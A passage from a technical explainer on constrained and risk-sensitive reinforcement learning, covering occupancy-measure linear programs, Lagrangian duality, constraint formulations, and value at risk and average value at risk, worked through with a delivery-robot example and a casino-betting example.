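The left side is the probability of being in s′ at step h + 1, and the right side is the probability of arriving there from step h. Without this condition, the solution could place the agent in high-reward states it cannot reach.

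Finally, no q_h(s, a) can be negative, because each is a probability.

The policy follows from the solution by division:

π_h(a | s) = q_h(s, a) / Σ over b of q_h(s, b)

If the probability that the agent is in a given state and brakes is 0.06, and the probability that it is in that state and accelerates is 0.02, then the policy in that state is to brake three times out of four. The policy can choose any action in states that the agent never visits.

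*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that the same problem is not convex when the unknowns are the parameters of the policy. Suppose a robot earns 1 if it turns left at two junctions in a row. Policy A always turns left and policy B always turns right, so their average success rate is one half. Averaging their action probabilities gives a policy that turns left half the time at each junction and succeeds only a quarter of the time. If we average their occupancy measures instead, the resulting policy succeeds half the time, because only A reaches the junction that follows a left turn, and so the policy always turns left there. Any average of two occupancy measures is the occupancy measure of some policy, so the set of possible solutions is convex and a solver can't get stuck at a merely local optimum.

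The program needs the transition function, which a learning agent has to estimate. It has one variable for each combination of state, action and step, so it has a million variables for a task with 1,000 states, 10 actions and 100 steps.

For the delivery robot, the program is small enough to solve by hand. Each episode consists of one decision, so the occupancy measure is just the probability of each option. The short route has an expected cost of 0.05 × 20 = 1, the same as the long route. If x and y are the probabilities of the short and long routes, and the budget is 0.5, the robot has to maximise 10x + 6y subject to x + y ≤ 0.5. The short route earns 10 per unit of expected cost and the long one earns 6, so the robot should use the whole budget on the short route. It takes the short route with probability 0.5, stays in the depot otherwise, and earns 5 on average.

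### The price of a unit of cost

For tasks too large for a linear program, most methods replace the budget with a price. The Lagrangian charges the agent λ for each unit of expected cost above the budget, and credits it for each unit below:

L(π, λ) = J(π) − λ (J_c(π) − d)

For any fixed Lagrange multiplier λ ≥ 0, maximising the Lagrangian means solving an ordinary MDP with reward r − λc, so standard reinforcement-learning algorithms apply. Let g(λ) be the maximum of the Lagrangian over all policies. It is at least the best reward within the budget, because the Lagrangian of any policy within the budget is at least that policy's reward. The dual problem is to find the λ that minimises this upper bound. If the minimum equals the best reward within the budget, the problem has zero duality gap.

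For the delivery robot, the short route scores 10 − λ, the long route 6 − λ and the depot 0, and every policy receives the credit of 0.5λ. This gives

g(λ) = max(10 − λ, 0) + 0.5λ

The bound is 10 when the multiplier is 0, falls to 8 at a multiplier of 4 and to 5 at a multiplier of 10, and rises for larger multipliers. The optimal multiplier is therefore 10, and the bound of 5 matches the solution of the linear program. At this multiplier, the short route and the depot both score 0. The optimal multiplier is also the rate at which reward increases with the budget, so raising the budget from 0.5 to 0.6 would earn the robot one more unit of reward.

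Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, proved that the duality gap is zero whenever rewards and costs are bounded and the Slater condition holds. This condition requires some policy to have an expected cost of at most d − ξ, where the margin ξ > 0 is called the Slater gap.

Their proof depends on the convexity of the set of occupancy measures. If we average the occupancy measures of the best policies for two budgets, say 0.2 and 0.8, the resulting policy has an expected cost of at most 0.5 and earns the average of their rewards. The best reward for a budget of 0.5 is therefore at least that average. Since the same holds for any two budgets, the curve of best reward against budget is concave, so each additional unit of budget adds no more reward than the one before. A concave curve never rises above its tangent, and the slope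 of the tangent is the multiplier that closes the gap. The delivery robot's curve rises with slope 10 up to a budget of 1 and is flat after that, because the robot is already taking the short route every time.

The Slater gap bounds the optimal multiplier λ*. If a cautious policy earns J₀ and satisfies the constraint with margin ξ, its Lagrangian at λ* is at least J₀ + λ*ξ. No policy's Lagrangian at λ* exceeds the best permitted reward J*, so λ* ≤ (J* − J₀)/ξ. *Finite-Time Guarantees for Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (2026) gives a short proof of both zero duality gap and a bound on the multiplier for finite CMDPs. For the delivery robot, staying in the depot earns 0 with a margin of 0.5, so the bound is 5/0.5 = 10, which equals the optimal multiplier. With a budget of 0 there would be no margin, and any multiplier of 10 or more would solve the dual problem.

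Before 2019, Altman had shown in *Constrained Markov decision processes with total cost criteria* that the two linear programs for a CMDP have no duality gap under suitable conditions. Paternain and colleagues worked with continuous states and actions and extended the result to policies represented by neural networks. If a network can match any policy's action probabilities to within ε in every state, its occupancy measure differs from that policy's by at most ε/(1 − γ). They conclude that a sufficiently accurate network loses almost nothing, but the accuracy required is high. With ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the bound is 1, half the largest possible difference between two occupancy measures.

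### Why the best policy may have to randomise

An ordinary MDP always has a best policy that is deterministic, but under a budget the best policy may have to be random. Of the delivery robot's three deterministic policies, only staying in the depot has an expected cost below 0.5, and it earns nothing. The robot can earn 5 within the budget by tossing a coin to decide what to do.

*Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* proves that with M constraints, some optimal policy uses at most M more actions than a deterministic one. An agent with thousands of states and a single constraint therefore needs to randomise in at most one state.

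Some engineers would still prefer a deterministic policy. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* points out that a system that chooses its actions at random is hard to explain or hold accountable. But ruling out randomness can greatly reduce the achievable reward, and it makes the problem harder to solve. Even deciding whether any deterministic policy satisfies a set of constraints is NP-hard. The proof turns a map of N junctions and one-way streets into an MDP in which the agent receives a reward of 1 each time it leaves home. A deterministic policy always takes the same street out of a junction, so it returns home every N steps only if it visits every junction exactly once along the way. Two constraints force its discounted reward to equal the value of returning every N steps. Checking whether any deterministic policy satisfies them therefore amounts to deciding whether such a round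 trip exists, which is the NP-hard Hamiltonian cycle problem.

When the optimal policy is randomised, knowing the correct Lagrange multiplier is not enough to find it. With a multiplier of 9.99, the delivery robot's best policy is to take the short route every time, which has an expected cost of twice the budget. At 10.01, its best policy is never to leave the depot. At exactly 10, both policies and every mixture of them have the same score, so maximising the score does not single out the mixture whose expected cost equals the budget. For the same reason, algorithms that adjust the multiplier during learning can swing between the two extremes.

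*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) describes a monitoring task with the same difficulty. An agent must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and as much of the rest as possible at a base between them. To get from one region to the other it must pass through the base, where it can't stay for two steps in a row. Choosing between the available moves with equal probability solves the task, since the agent then spends a third of its time in each place. No fixed rewards for the three places reliably produce this behaviour. If the base has the highest reward, the agent returns to it every second step and has only half its time left for the two regions, which need two thirds. If one region has the highest reward, the agent stays there. If all three rewards are equal, every policy is optimal.

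Calvo-Fullana and colleagues address this problem by making the current Lagrange multipliers an input to the policy and continuing to adjust them after training. If the agent neglects a region it is required to visit, the multiplier for that region rises until the agent goes there. They proved that the agent meets its requirements in the long run with probability 1 and earns close to the optimal reward. This guarantee covers the agent's behaviour over time, and no single policy along the way needs to be close to optimal.

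### Limits at each step, with certainty, or in probability

The delivery robot's optimal policy keeps the average cost within the budget of 0.5, but in 2.5 per cent of episodes the robot has an accident that costs 20, which is 40 times the budget. Other kinds of constraint would rule out such accidents or make them rarer. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) compares seven kinds.

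| What the constraint limits | Formula, without discounting |
| --- | --- |
| Expected total cost | E[total cost] ≤ d |
| Expected time in unsafe states | E[number of unsafe steps] ≤ d |
| Probability of ever being unsafe | Pr(at least one unsafe step) ≤ δ |
| Expected cost of each step | E[cost of step h] ≤ d_h for every h |
| Total cost, with certainty | Pr(total cost ≤ d) = 1 |
| Cost of each step, with certainty | Pr(cost of step h ≤ d) = 1 for every h |
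| Cost of each step, with certainty and a changing limit | Pr(cost of step h ≤ d_h) = 1 for every h |

Some of these convert easily. A limit on the expected time in unsafe states is a limit on expected total cost when each unsafe step costs 1. It also limits the probability of ever being unsafe, because that probability can't exceed the expected number of unsafe steps. But it can be far stricter than necessary for that purpose. For the robot that rarely gets stuck against a wall but then stays there for 50 steps, the expected number of unsafe steps is 50 times the probability. If the designer assigns a cost only to the first unsafe step of an episode, the two quantities are equal, and a CMDP can limit the probability exactly. The state then has to record whether the agent has already been unsafe.

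Wachi and colleagues convert a limit d on total cost into a limit on each step by tracking the remaining budget. Since costs are never negative, the total stays within d exactly when no step costs more than the budget that remains. When the limit must hold with certainty, a practical method is to include the remaining budget in the agent's state and have the agent avoid any action that might exceed it.

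They apply the same conversion to expected cost, but the limit for each step is then the expected remaining budget, which depends on the policy. No set of limits fixed in advance would be equivalent. For example, with a budget of 1 for two steps, the agent may incur a cost of 1 at either step. Fixed limits that permit both choices must be at least 1 each, so they would also permit a total cost of 2.

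Any policy whose total cost never exceeds d also has an expected cost of at most d. The reverse holds only for a budget of zero, an exception that *SB-TRPO* (2025) uses. If costs can't be negative and their expected total is zero, the total cost is zero with probability one. For positive budgets, a limit on expected cost only weakly restricts large costs. By Markov's inequality, the probability of a cost of m or more is at most d/m, which is 2.5 per cent for a budget of 0.5 and a cost of 20. The delivery robot's optimal policy thus has accidents as often as the budget allows.

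Each episode of the delivery task has one step, so per-step and per-episode limits are the same. The best policy still varies greatly with the kind of constraint.

| Constraint | Best policy | Expected reward | Episodes with an accident |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Expected cost at most 0.5 | Short route 50%, depot 50% | 5 | 2.5% |
| Cost at most 0.5 with certainty | Depot | 0 | None |
| Cost at most 1 with certainty | Long route | 6 | None |
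| At most a 1% chance of a cost above 1 | Short route 20%, long route 80% | 6.8 | 1% |

The policies in the last two rows earn more than the one in the first row and have fewer accidents, but an expected-cost budget of 0.5 excludes them because their expected cost is 1. Wear with a cost of 1 on every trip has the same expected cost as a 5 per cent chance of a collision with a cost of 20.

### Arguments for and against limiting expected cost

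The expected-cost form is popular largely because it is easy to compute with. A planner that knows the environment can find the exact optimum with a linear program. For large tasks, researchers can reuse algorithms designed for MDPs, because the penalised reward r − λc adds up over steps just as ordinary reward does. Nearly half of the works that Wachi and colleagues list use this form. However, its guarantees are usually about the final policy. Among the listed works in which the agent learns by acting, only one of the 17 on expected cost guarantees safety during training, compared with seven of the eight that require the cost of each step to stay within a fixed limit with certainty.

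A budget is also easier to choose than a penalty, whose effect is hard to predict. The delivery robot is an extreme case, since every penalty below 10 gives the same expected cost of 1 and every penalty above 10 gives 0. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that an agent may collide despite a penalty if its value estimates are poor in unfamiliar states. A budget doesn't solve that problem, because the agent still has to estimate its expected cost.

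The main objection is that the constraint limits only the average cost, not how cost is distributed across runs. *SteinGate* (2026) argues that an expected-cost limit lets a policy offset rare catastrophic failures with many safe runs. Whether that matters depends on what the cost represents. If it is money, a firm that runs 10,000 deliveries under the optimal policy will pay about 5,000, give or take a few hundred, and has little reason to care which deliveries incur it. But if a cost of 20 represents an injured pedestrian, the safe deliveries do not reduce the harm to that person.

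Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, measured how uneven costs are in practice. They trained policies with five standard algorithms on simulated navigation tasks with a budget of 25 per episode, then ran each policy for 100 episodes. The ten highest-cost episodes averaged between 4.4 and 18.2 times the budget. The mean cost over all episodes also exceeded the budget in eight of the nine combinations of algorithm and task. The exception was the CPO algorithm on the easiest task. Its mean cost was 19, but its worst tenth of episodes averaged 139, and its reward was only about a ninth of that of the best algorithms on that task. The results are therefore stronger evidence that the algorithms exceed their budgets than that policies within budget have dangerous tails.

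*SB-TRPO* argues against any positive budget, on the grounds that no amount of catastrophic failure is acceptable. With a budget of zero, the distribution of cost across outcomes no longer matters, but the delivery robot cannot leave its depot, and in any task where every policy carries some risk, no policy is permitted. A less drastic fix is to keep a positive budget but apply it to the average cost of the worst outcomes, called the average value at risk. This measure distinguishes the short route from the long one even though their expected costs are equal.

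## Average value at risk for a single decision

The delivery robot's short route has a 5 per cent chance of a cost of 20, so its expected cost is the same as that of the long route, which always has a cost of 1. To distinguish the two routes, a measure has to depend on how high the cost is in the bad episodes. The two best-known measures of this kind, value at risk and average value at risk, come from finance, where banks had the same problem with investment losses. When an episode contains several decisions, the result also depends on whether the measure is applied once to the total cost or again at every step.

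### Two measures of the worst outcomes

Both measures need a tail fraction α, the share of worst outcomes that the designer wants to look at. The value at risk (VaR) of a random cost X is the lowest level that X exceeds with probability at most α:

VaR_α(X) = min{ x : Pr(X > x) ≤ α }

At α = 0.1, the VaR of the short route is 0, because only 5 per cent of episodes have a cost above 0. The VaR of the long route is 1. A robot that minimises VaR therefore chooses the short route, which is the one with the collisions.

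Acerbi and Tasche (2001), in *Expected Shortfall*, describe VaR as the minimum loss in the worst cases, and object that it does not depend on how serious the other losses in that group are. Majumdar and Pavone (2017), in *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?*, give an extreme example. One controller has a loss of 1, 2 or 3 with probabilities 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. Another has a loss of 1, 1.99 or ten billion with the same probabilities. At α = 0.3 the first has a VaR of 2 and the second a VaR of 1.99, so the second is preferable by this measure.

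The average value at risk (AVaR) is the mean cost over the worst share α of outcomes. Formally, it averages the VaR over all tail fractions up to α:

AVaR_α(X) = (1/α) ∫₀^α VaR_u(X) du

On the short route, VaR_u is 20 for u below 0.05 and 0 from there on, so its average between 0 and 0.1 is 10. In a typical run of 100 episodes, the worst ten would be five collisions and five harmless trips. The long route has an AVaR of 1, so a robot that minimises AVaR chooses it. At α = 1, AVaR equals the expected cost, and as α approaches 0, it approaches the worst case.

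AVaR is never lower than VaR at the same α, so if a policy keeps AVaR within a budget d, its cost exceeds d with probability at most α. But a policy can meet that probability limit and still exceed the budget on AVaR. On the short route, only 5 per cent of episodes have a cost above 1, but the AVaR is 10.

### Why "the mean beyond the VaR" can be wrong

Many texts describe AVaR as the mean of the costs above the VaR. This is correct for a continuous distribution, in which no single cost has a positive probability. If a cost is spread evenly between 0 and 10, its VaR at α = 0.1 is 9, and its AVaR is 9.5, the mean of the costs above 9.

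For other distributions, *Risk-Adaptive Approaches to Stochastic Optimization* (Royset, 2022) warns that the description can fail whether or not the mean includes the VaR itself. On the short route, the VaR is 0. The mean of all costs of at least 0 is 1, because it includes every episode, and the mean of all costs above 0 is 20, because it includes only collisions. The AVaR of 10 is between the two because the worst tenth of episodes contains all the collisions and only some of the harmless trips. *Risk management using conditional Value-at-Risk*, a talk abstract, calls this splitting the atom of probability at the VaR.

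One of the measure's names, conditional value at risk (CVaR), still reflects the misleading description. The measure is also called expected shortfall, tail value at risk and superquantile, and Royset now treats all these names as synonyms.

Conventions for the level and the sign also differ. Royset writes 0.9 for the worst tenth, as do Bäuerle and Ott in *Markov Decision Processes with Average-Value-at-Risk Criteria*. Acerbi and Tasche write 0.1 but count gains as positive, so a cost is negative. Majumdar and Pavone's formula averages the worst share α, although they refer in the text to the upper (1 − α)-tail. Confusing 0.1 with 0.9 would give the short route an AVaR of 1.11 and make it look almost as safe as the long one.

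### A formula for optimisation

Rockafellar and Uryasev, in *Optimization of conditional value-at-risk*, introduced a way to minimise AVaR without knowing the VaR in advance. It rests on the identity

AVaR_α(X) = min over s of { s + (1/α) E[(X − s)₊] }

where (X − s)₊ is the amount by which X exceeds s, or zero if it doesn't. Royset explains s as money that a firm sets aside now to meet a future cost. Each unit of cost that the reserve fails to cover counts 1/α times. Adding one unit to the reserve costs 1 and saves Pr(X > s)/α on average, which is worthwhile as long as X exceeds s with probability greater than α. The best reserve is therefore the VaR.

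For the short route at α = 0.1, a reserve of 0 gives 10 × 0.05 × 20 = 10. A reserve of 4 gives 4 + 10 × 0.05 × 16 = 12, and a reserve of 20 gives 20. At α = 0.05, every reserve from 0 to 20 gives the same minimum, 20.

The identity also simplifies constraints. A policy satisfies AVaR_α(X) ≤ d exactly when some s makes the expression in braces at most d, and for a fixed s that is a limit on an expected value. The delivery robot can then solve a linear program for each candidate s and keep the best result. Its best policies at α = 0.1 are:

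| AVaR budget | Best policy | Expected reward | Episodes with an accident |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | Short route 5%, depot 95% | 0.5 | 0.25% |
| 1 | Long route | 6 | None |
| 2 | Short route 10.5%, long route 89.5% | 6.42 | 0.53% |

The reward jumps between the first two rows because a robot has an AVaR of 1 whether it takes the long route in every episode or takes it in a tenth of them and stays in the depot for the rest.

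Randomising between two policies can exceed an AVaR budget even when each policy meets it, which never happens with expected cost. Always taking the long route has an AVaR of 1, and so does taking the short route with probability 0.1 and otherwise staying in the depot. Tossing a coin to choose between these two policies gives an AVaR of 1.475. The convexity argument that shows the duality gap is zero for expected cost therefore doesn't apply to AVaR.

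### Coherence

In *Coherent Measures of Risk* (1999), Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues proposed four properties that a risk measure ρ should have, and called measures with all four coherent. Majumdar and Pavone interpret these properties for robots by imagining an agency that makes a robot's owner deposit ρ(X) to cover the robot's future costs X.

| Property | Formula | Meaning for the deposit |
| --- | --- | --- |
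| Monotonicity | If X ≤ Y in every outcome, ρ(X) ≤ ρ(Y) | A robot that always costs less needs no larger deposit |
| Translation | ρ(X + c) = ρ(X) + c | A fixed extra cost raises the deposit by the same amount |
| Scaling | ρ(bX) = bρ(X) for b ≥ 0 | Doubling every cost doubles the deposit |
| Subadditivity | ρ(X + Y) ≤ ρ(X) + ρ(Y) | Two robots together need no more than the sum of their deposits |

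AVaR has all four properties, and VaR lacks subadditivity. Suppose three robots take short routes in different towns, so that their accidents are independent. At α = 0.1 each has a VaR of 0. The chance that at least one has an accident is 14 per cent, so the VaR of their total cost is 20. An agency that set deposits by VaR would collect nothing from three separate owners but 20 from a company that owned all three. The AVaR of the total is about 21.5, less than the 30 that the separate owners would deposit in total if the agency used AVaR.

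Acerbi and Tasche's proof that AVaR is subadditive is short when the costs come from a sample. From 100 paired runs of two robots, we can pick the ten with the highest combined cost. Each robot's average cost over those ten runs is at most its average over its own ten worst runs, so the average combined cost is at most the sum of the two robots' worst-ten averages.

A risk measure that is not subadditive can discourage spreading risk. In an example from Royset, an investor divides a million dollars between two independent instruments, each of which loses two dollars per dollar invested with probability 0.1 and otherwise gains one. An investor who minimises VaR at α = 0.1 puts all the money in one instrument, while one who minimises AVaR splits it equally, which cuts the chance of losing two million dollars from 10 per cent to 1 per cent. According to Majumdar and Pavone, the Basel Committee,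 which sets international standards for banks, replaced VaR with AVaR in its guidelines on market risk in 2014.

Not everyone accepts all four properties. Föllmer and Weber (2015), in *The Axiomatic Approach to Risk Measures for Capital Determination*, question scaling because it implies that an acceptable position stays acceptable however much the investor scales it up. Majumdar and Pavone are themselves unsure about subadditivity in low-level control. A humanoid robot may have one cost for leaning and another for looking away from its target, but it can't do the two tasks separately, so it's unclear what the sum of the two risks would mean.

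### An adversary who changes the probabilities

AVaR is also an expected cost under pessimistic probabilities. If X takes the value xᵢ with probability pᵢ, then

AVaR_α(X) = max over q of Σ qᵢxᵢ, where 0 ≤ qᵢ ≤ pᵢ/α and Σ qᵢ = 1

An adversary chooses new probabilities q to maximize the expected cost, but can't multiply any probability by more than 1/α. At α = 0.1, the adversary can raise the chance of a collision on the short route from 0.05 to 0.5, which gives an expected cost of 10. On the long route, the adversary can't raise the expected cost, because every outcome costs 1.

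Royset illustrates the equivalence with two decision makers who always agree. Mr. Averse trusts the probabilities but dislikes risk, so he compares AVaRs. Ms. Ambiguous doesn't mind risk but distrusts the probabilities, so she compares expected costs under the worst permitted q. A limit on AVaR therefore also limits expected cost when the designer has underestimated the probability of an accident, provided that no outcome is more than 1/α times as likely as in the model. It doesn't protect against an accident that has probability zero in the model, because 1/α times zero is still zero.

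Every coherent risk measure has a similar form, with its own set of probabilities that the adversary can choose from. The set contains only the original p for the expected cost, and every distribution over the possible outcomes for the worst case.

### Variance, exponential utility and the worst case

The long route also has lower risk than the short one under three other measures. The first is the mean plus the variance. The second is entropic risk, (1/γ) log E[e^(γX)], which corresponds to an exponential utility function and gives more weight to high costs as γ grows. The third is the highest possible cost.

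| Measure | Short route | Long route |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Expected cost | 1 | 1 |
| VaR, α = 0.1 | 0 | 1 |
| AVaR, α = 0.1 | 10 | 1 |
| Mean plus variance | 20 | 1 |
| Entropic risk, γ = 0.1 | 2.8 | 1 |
| Worst case | 20 | 1 |

Variance penalises unusually low costs as much as unusually high ones, so ranking decisions by mean plus variance can violate monotonicity. In an example from Majumdar and Pavone, one controller costs 1, 2, 3 or 4 with equal probability, and another costs 2, 2, 3 or 4 in the same four situations. The first is never worse and sometimes better, but its mean plus variance is 3.75, against 3.44 for the second. A cost and its mirror image also have the same variance. Royset compares two costs with the same mean and variance, one of which can reach 1 while the other never exceeds ⅓. At α = 0.2 their AVaRs are 0.404 and 0.230, but VaR is slightly lower for the cost with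 the worse extremes, at 0.106 against 0.122.

Entropic risk is monotone. Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz (2023) report in *Markov Decision Processes with Risk-Sensitive Criteria* that it is the most widely used risk measure for sequential decisions, mainly because it is mathematically convenient. It is close to the mean plus γ/2 times the variance for small γ and approaches the worst case for large γ. It lacks the scaling property. For example, doubling the cost of a collision to 40 raises the entropic risk of the short route from 2.8 to 13. Anyone who shares Föllmer and Weber's doubts about scaling may see this as an advantage, but changing the unit of cost can change the decision unless the designer also adjusts γ.

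The exponential also gives enormous weight to rare, very high costs. At γ = 0.1, a one-in-a-million chance of a cost of 200 has an entropic risk of about 62, so the agent would prefer a certain cost of 60 to the gamble. This result depends heavily on a probability that a designer can hardly know. The AVaR of the same gamble at α = 0.1 is only 0.002, which would be far too low if a cost of 200 represented something intolerable.

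The worst case is a coherent risk measure, and a designer can use it without knowing any probabilities. But it assigns the short route a risk of 20 whether collisions happen in one episode out of twenty or one in a billion. An autonomous car whose goal was never to crash "would never leave the garage", as Majumdar and Pavone remark.

### Choosing α, and costs outside the tail

The definition of AVaR does not fix α, and the choice of α can change which option has the lower AVaR. Suppose the alternative to the short route is a bumpy one that costs 4 in half of all episodes and nothing in the others. The short route has the lower AVaR when α is above 0.25, and the bumpy one does when α is below 0.25. A designer could therefore choose α to get the answer they prefer.

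One reply is that small changes in α matter little. Acerbi and Tasche (2002), in *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall*, proved that AVaR varies continuously with α, whereas VaR can jump. The VaR of the short route is 20 for any α just below 0.05 and 0 at 0.05, while its AVaR declines smoothly from 20 as α rises above 0.05. The adversary also gives α a practical meaning. A designer who thinks the estimated accident probability could be too low by a factor of ten has a reason to choose 0.1. Neither reply yields a uniquely correct α, but a penalty weight or γ is at least as arbitrary and harder to interpret.

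Another objection is that AVaR ignores everything outside the tail. A route that costs 1 in a tenth of episodes and nothing otherwise has the same AVaR at α = 0.1 as the long route, which costs 1 every time, although its expected cost is a tenth as high. The designer can also limit expected cost, or average AVaRs at several tail fractions. Giving equal weight to α = 1 and α = 0.1 yields 0.55 for the first route and 1 for the long one. These weighted averages are also coherent. Majumdar and Pavone recommend the whole class for robots and cite a theorem that it contains every coherent measure that meets two further conditions: the measure depends only on the probabilities of the different costs, and when costs rise and fall together, the risk of their sum equals the sum of their risks.

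AVaR responds to every change in the size of the losses in the tail. Föllmer and Weber note that VaR is robust in the classical statistical sense, which requires insensitivity to extremes, and that AVaR by design is not. The drawback of this sensitivity is that AVaR depends on the rarest episodes, which have the largest losses, and a learning agent has the fewest examples of these.

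## Average value at risk over a sequence of decisions

When an episode contains more than one decision, a designer can apply AVaR once, to the episode's total cost (static AVaR), or apply it again at every step (nested AVaR). Static AVaR has the clearer meaning, but an agent can't plan for it by ordinary backward induction, even if it knows every probability.

### Why planning backwards fails

Backward induction relies on the principle of optimality, under which an optimal plan remains optimal from every state it leads to. Bäuerle and Ott give a three-state example in which static AVaR violates this principle. In state 1, the agent can gamble or pay. Gambling costs nothing at that step, and the agent then stays in state 1 or moves to state 2 with equal probability. Every step in state 2 costs 1. Paying costs 0.5 and takes the agent to state 3, where it incurs no further cost. An episode has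 two steps, α is 0.5, and the discount factor β is 0.4, so a cost at the second step is multiplied by 0.4.

| Plan | Total cost | AVaR |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gamble, then gamble again if still in state 1 | 0 or 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Gamble, then pay if still in state 1 | 0.2 or 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Pay | 0.5 | 0.5 |

If the agent starts with a gamble, the worst half of episodes are those that reach state 2, and each has a cost of 0.4. The agent's actions in the other half don't affect AVaR, so the two plans tie. But once the agent is in state 1 with one step left, gambling is better than paying, with an AVaR of 0 rather than 0.5.

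Backward induction would still find an optimal plan here, because the better continuation is part of one. It does worse in an example from *Two steps to risk sensitivity* (Gagne and Dayan, 2021), where the outcomes are gains and the agent tries to maximize the average of the worst tenth of them. If the agent's first move is to the right, it gains 2 with probability 0.9 and otherwise reaches a state B. There it can take 0 for certain or a bet that yields 1 with probability 0.9 and −2 with probability 0.1.

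At B, the certain 0 looks better than the bet because the worst tenth of the bet's outcomes average −2. At the start, the bet looks better because the worst tenth of episodes are exactly those that reach B, and the bet averages 0.7 over them. Backward induction chooses the certain 0 at B, which gives the worse plan as judged from the start. An agent that starts with the better plan will abandon it if it plans again with the same α at B, which is called time inconsistency. Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz call a decision problem time-consistent if the original solution is still optimal when the problem is solved again at a later stage.

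### A running threshold

Bäuerle and Ott's solution starts from Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula, which expresses AVaR as a minimum over a reserve s. If C is the total cost of an episode, the agent has to find

min over π of min over s of { s + (1/α) E[(C − s)₊] }

Two minimisations can always trade places, so this equals

min over s of { s + (1/α) · min over π of E[(C − s)₊] }

For a fixed s, the agent now has to minimise only an expected value, the expected amount by which the total cost exceeds the threshold s. It can do this by backward induction if it keeps track of how much of the threshold remains. Let c be the cost of the first step and C′ the discounted total from the second step on, so that C = c + βC′. Then

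(C − s)₊ = β (C′ − (s − c)/β)₊

After paying c, the agent therefore faces the same kind of problem with a new threshold:

s′ = (s − c)/β

Without discounting, the new threshold is simply the old one minus the cost. With discounting, the division by β expresses it in the units of the next step. Let x be the state of the environment, and let wₙ(x, s) be the smallest expected excess with n steps left. It satisfies

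wₙ(x, s) = β · min over a of E[ wₙ₋₁(x′, (s − c)/β) ]

with w₀(x, s) = max(−s, 0). This is the recursion of an ordinary MDP whose state is the pair (x, s). The agent solves it for every starting threshold and then picks the s that minimises s + w(x, s)/α.

In the three-state example, s = 0.4 is an optimal starting threshold. After a first step with no cost, it grows to 0.4/0.4 = 1. An agent still in state 1 can incur at most 0.5 more in cost, which is below the threshold, so the recursion correctly assigns gambling and paying the same value. In Gagne and Dayan's example, the threshold can be a gain of 2. Every outcome at B falls short of it, so the agent minimises its expected shortfall by taking the bet, as it planned.

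An optimal agent's attitude to risk therefore changes during an episode. Once its costs have exceeded the threshold, every further unit of cost counts in full, so it minimises expected cost as a risk-neutral agent would. If its costs have been so low that it can no longer reach the threshold, further costs do not count and it has no reason to reduce them. This is why the plan that incurs an unnecessary cost of 0.5 in state 1 is optimal.

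Bäuerle and Ott proved that an optimal policy exists if costs are bounded, the action sets are compact and a continuity condition holds. Every finite MDP meets the last two conditions. The policy depends only on the current state, the current threshold and the number of steps left. In tasks that never end, with β below 1, it doesn't depend on the number of steps either. *Sample Complexity for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Optimal Control* (2026) proves for static risk measures more generally that the best policy is deterministic and depends on the history only through the accumulated cost. *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (2026) uses the same extended state to train policies from human preferences.

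These results are about minimising AVaR. An agent that maximises reward within an AVaR budget d may still have to randomise, as the delivery robot did with a budget of 2. Fixing s turns the AVaR budget into a limit on an expected value, so the problem becomes a constrained MDP over pairs of state and threshold.

With α fixed, the solution is not time-consistent, as the agent at B illustrates. Bäuerle and Ott point out that a decision maker could instead express risk aversion by choosing the threshold s. The rest of the optimal policy then stays optimal at every later step for the updated threshold, and no decision depends on outcomes that can no longer occur.

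If the threshold starts at d, the same update tracks the remaining budget under a hard limit of d on the total cost. Sauté RL, a method for such limits, adds the remaining budget to the state and replaces the reward with a large penalty once the budget is overspent. AVaR instead allows some overspending and takes its size into account.

### Five games in a favourable casino

Bäuerle and Ott illustrate the method with a gambler who starts with a capital of 5 and plays five games. Before each game she bets any whole amount she can afford, which she wins with probability 0.8 and loses otherwise. The cost is 400 minus her final capital, so a threshold s on cost means a target of 400 − s for her capital. She minimises her expected shortfall below that target.

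At α = 0.877 the target is 160, the most she can reach. Minimising the shortfall is then the same as maximising expected capital, and since the odds are in her favour, she stakes everything in every game. She has a 33 per cent chance of winning all five games and ending with 160; otherwise she ends with nothing. At α = 0.025 the target is 5, which she already has, so she never bets.

Bäuerle and Ott simulated each optimal policy 100,000 times and computed the average final capital over the worst share α of the runs, for several values of α:

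| Policy optimal for | α = 0.877 | α = 0.623 | α = 0.339 | α = 0.147 | α = 0.025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| α = 0.877 (stake everything) | 36.91 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| α = 0.623 | 18.23 | 14.66 | 5.36 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| α = 0.339 | 9.91 | 9.47 | 8.19 | 4.89 | 0.00 |
| α = 0.147 | 7.66 | 7.52 | 7.12 | 5.96 | 0.00 |
| α = 0.025 (never bet) | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 |

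Each policy has the highest score at the α for which it is optimal, but some do very badly at other values of α. Staking everything scores 0 at α = 0.623, because the gambler loses everything in 67 per cent of runs. Even the fairly cautious policy for α = 0.147 leaves her with nothing in the worst 2.5 per cent of runs. A good AVaR at one α gives no protection against disasters rarer than α. Never betting avoids every loss, but at α = 0.877 it scores less than a seventh as much as the boldest policy.

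The example is small, but it shows why the method takes a lot of computation. The best threshold could lie anywhere between 0 and 400, and each candidate requires solving a decision process. The function to minimise over s is generally not convex, so it may have several local minima. Its slope never exceeds (1 + α)/α, so searching a fine enough grid of thresholds will get close to the best one. But this bound is 3 at α = 0.5 and 41 at α = 0.025, so small tail fractions may need a much finer grid. In most tasks the threshold also adds a continuous variable to the state. The casino example doesn't need this extra variable because the gambler's capital already shows how much she has won or lost.

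### Applying AVaR at every step

Nested AVaR avoids the extra variable. In 2010, Ruszczynski, in *Risk-Averse Dynamic Programming for Markov Decision Processes*, introduced Markov risk measures, which assess the risk of each step from the current state alone. With AVaR as the measure, the recursion is

V(x) = min over a of { c(x, a) + β AVaR_α(V(x′)) }

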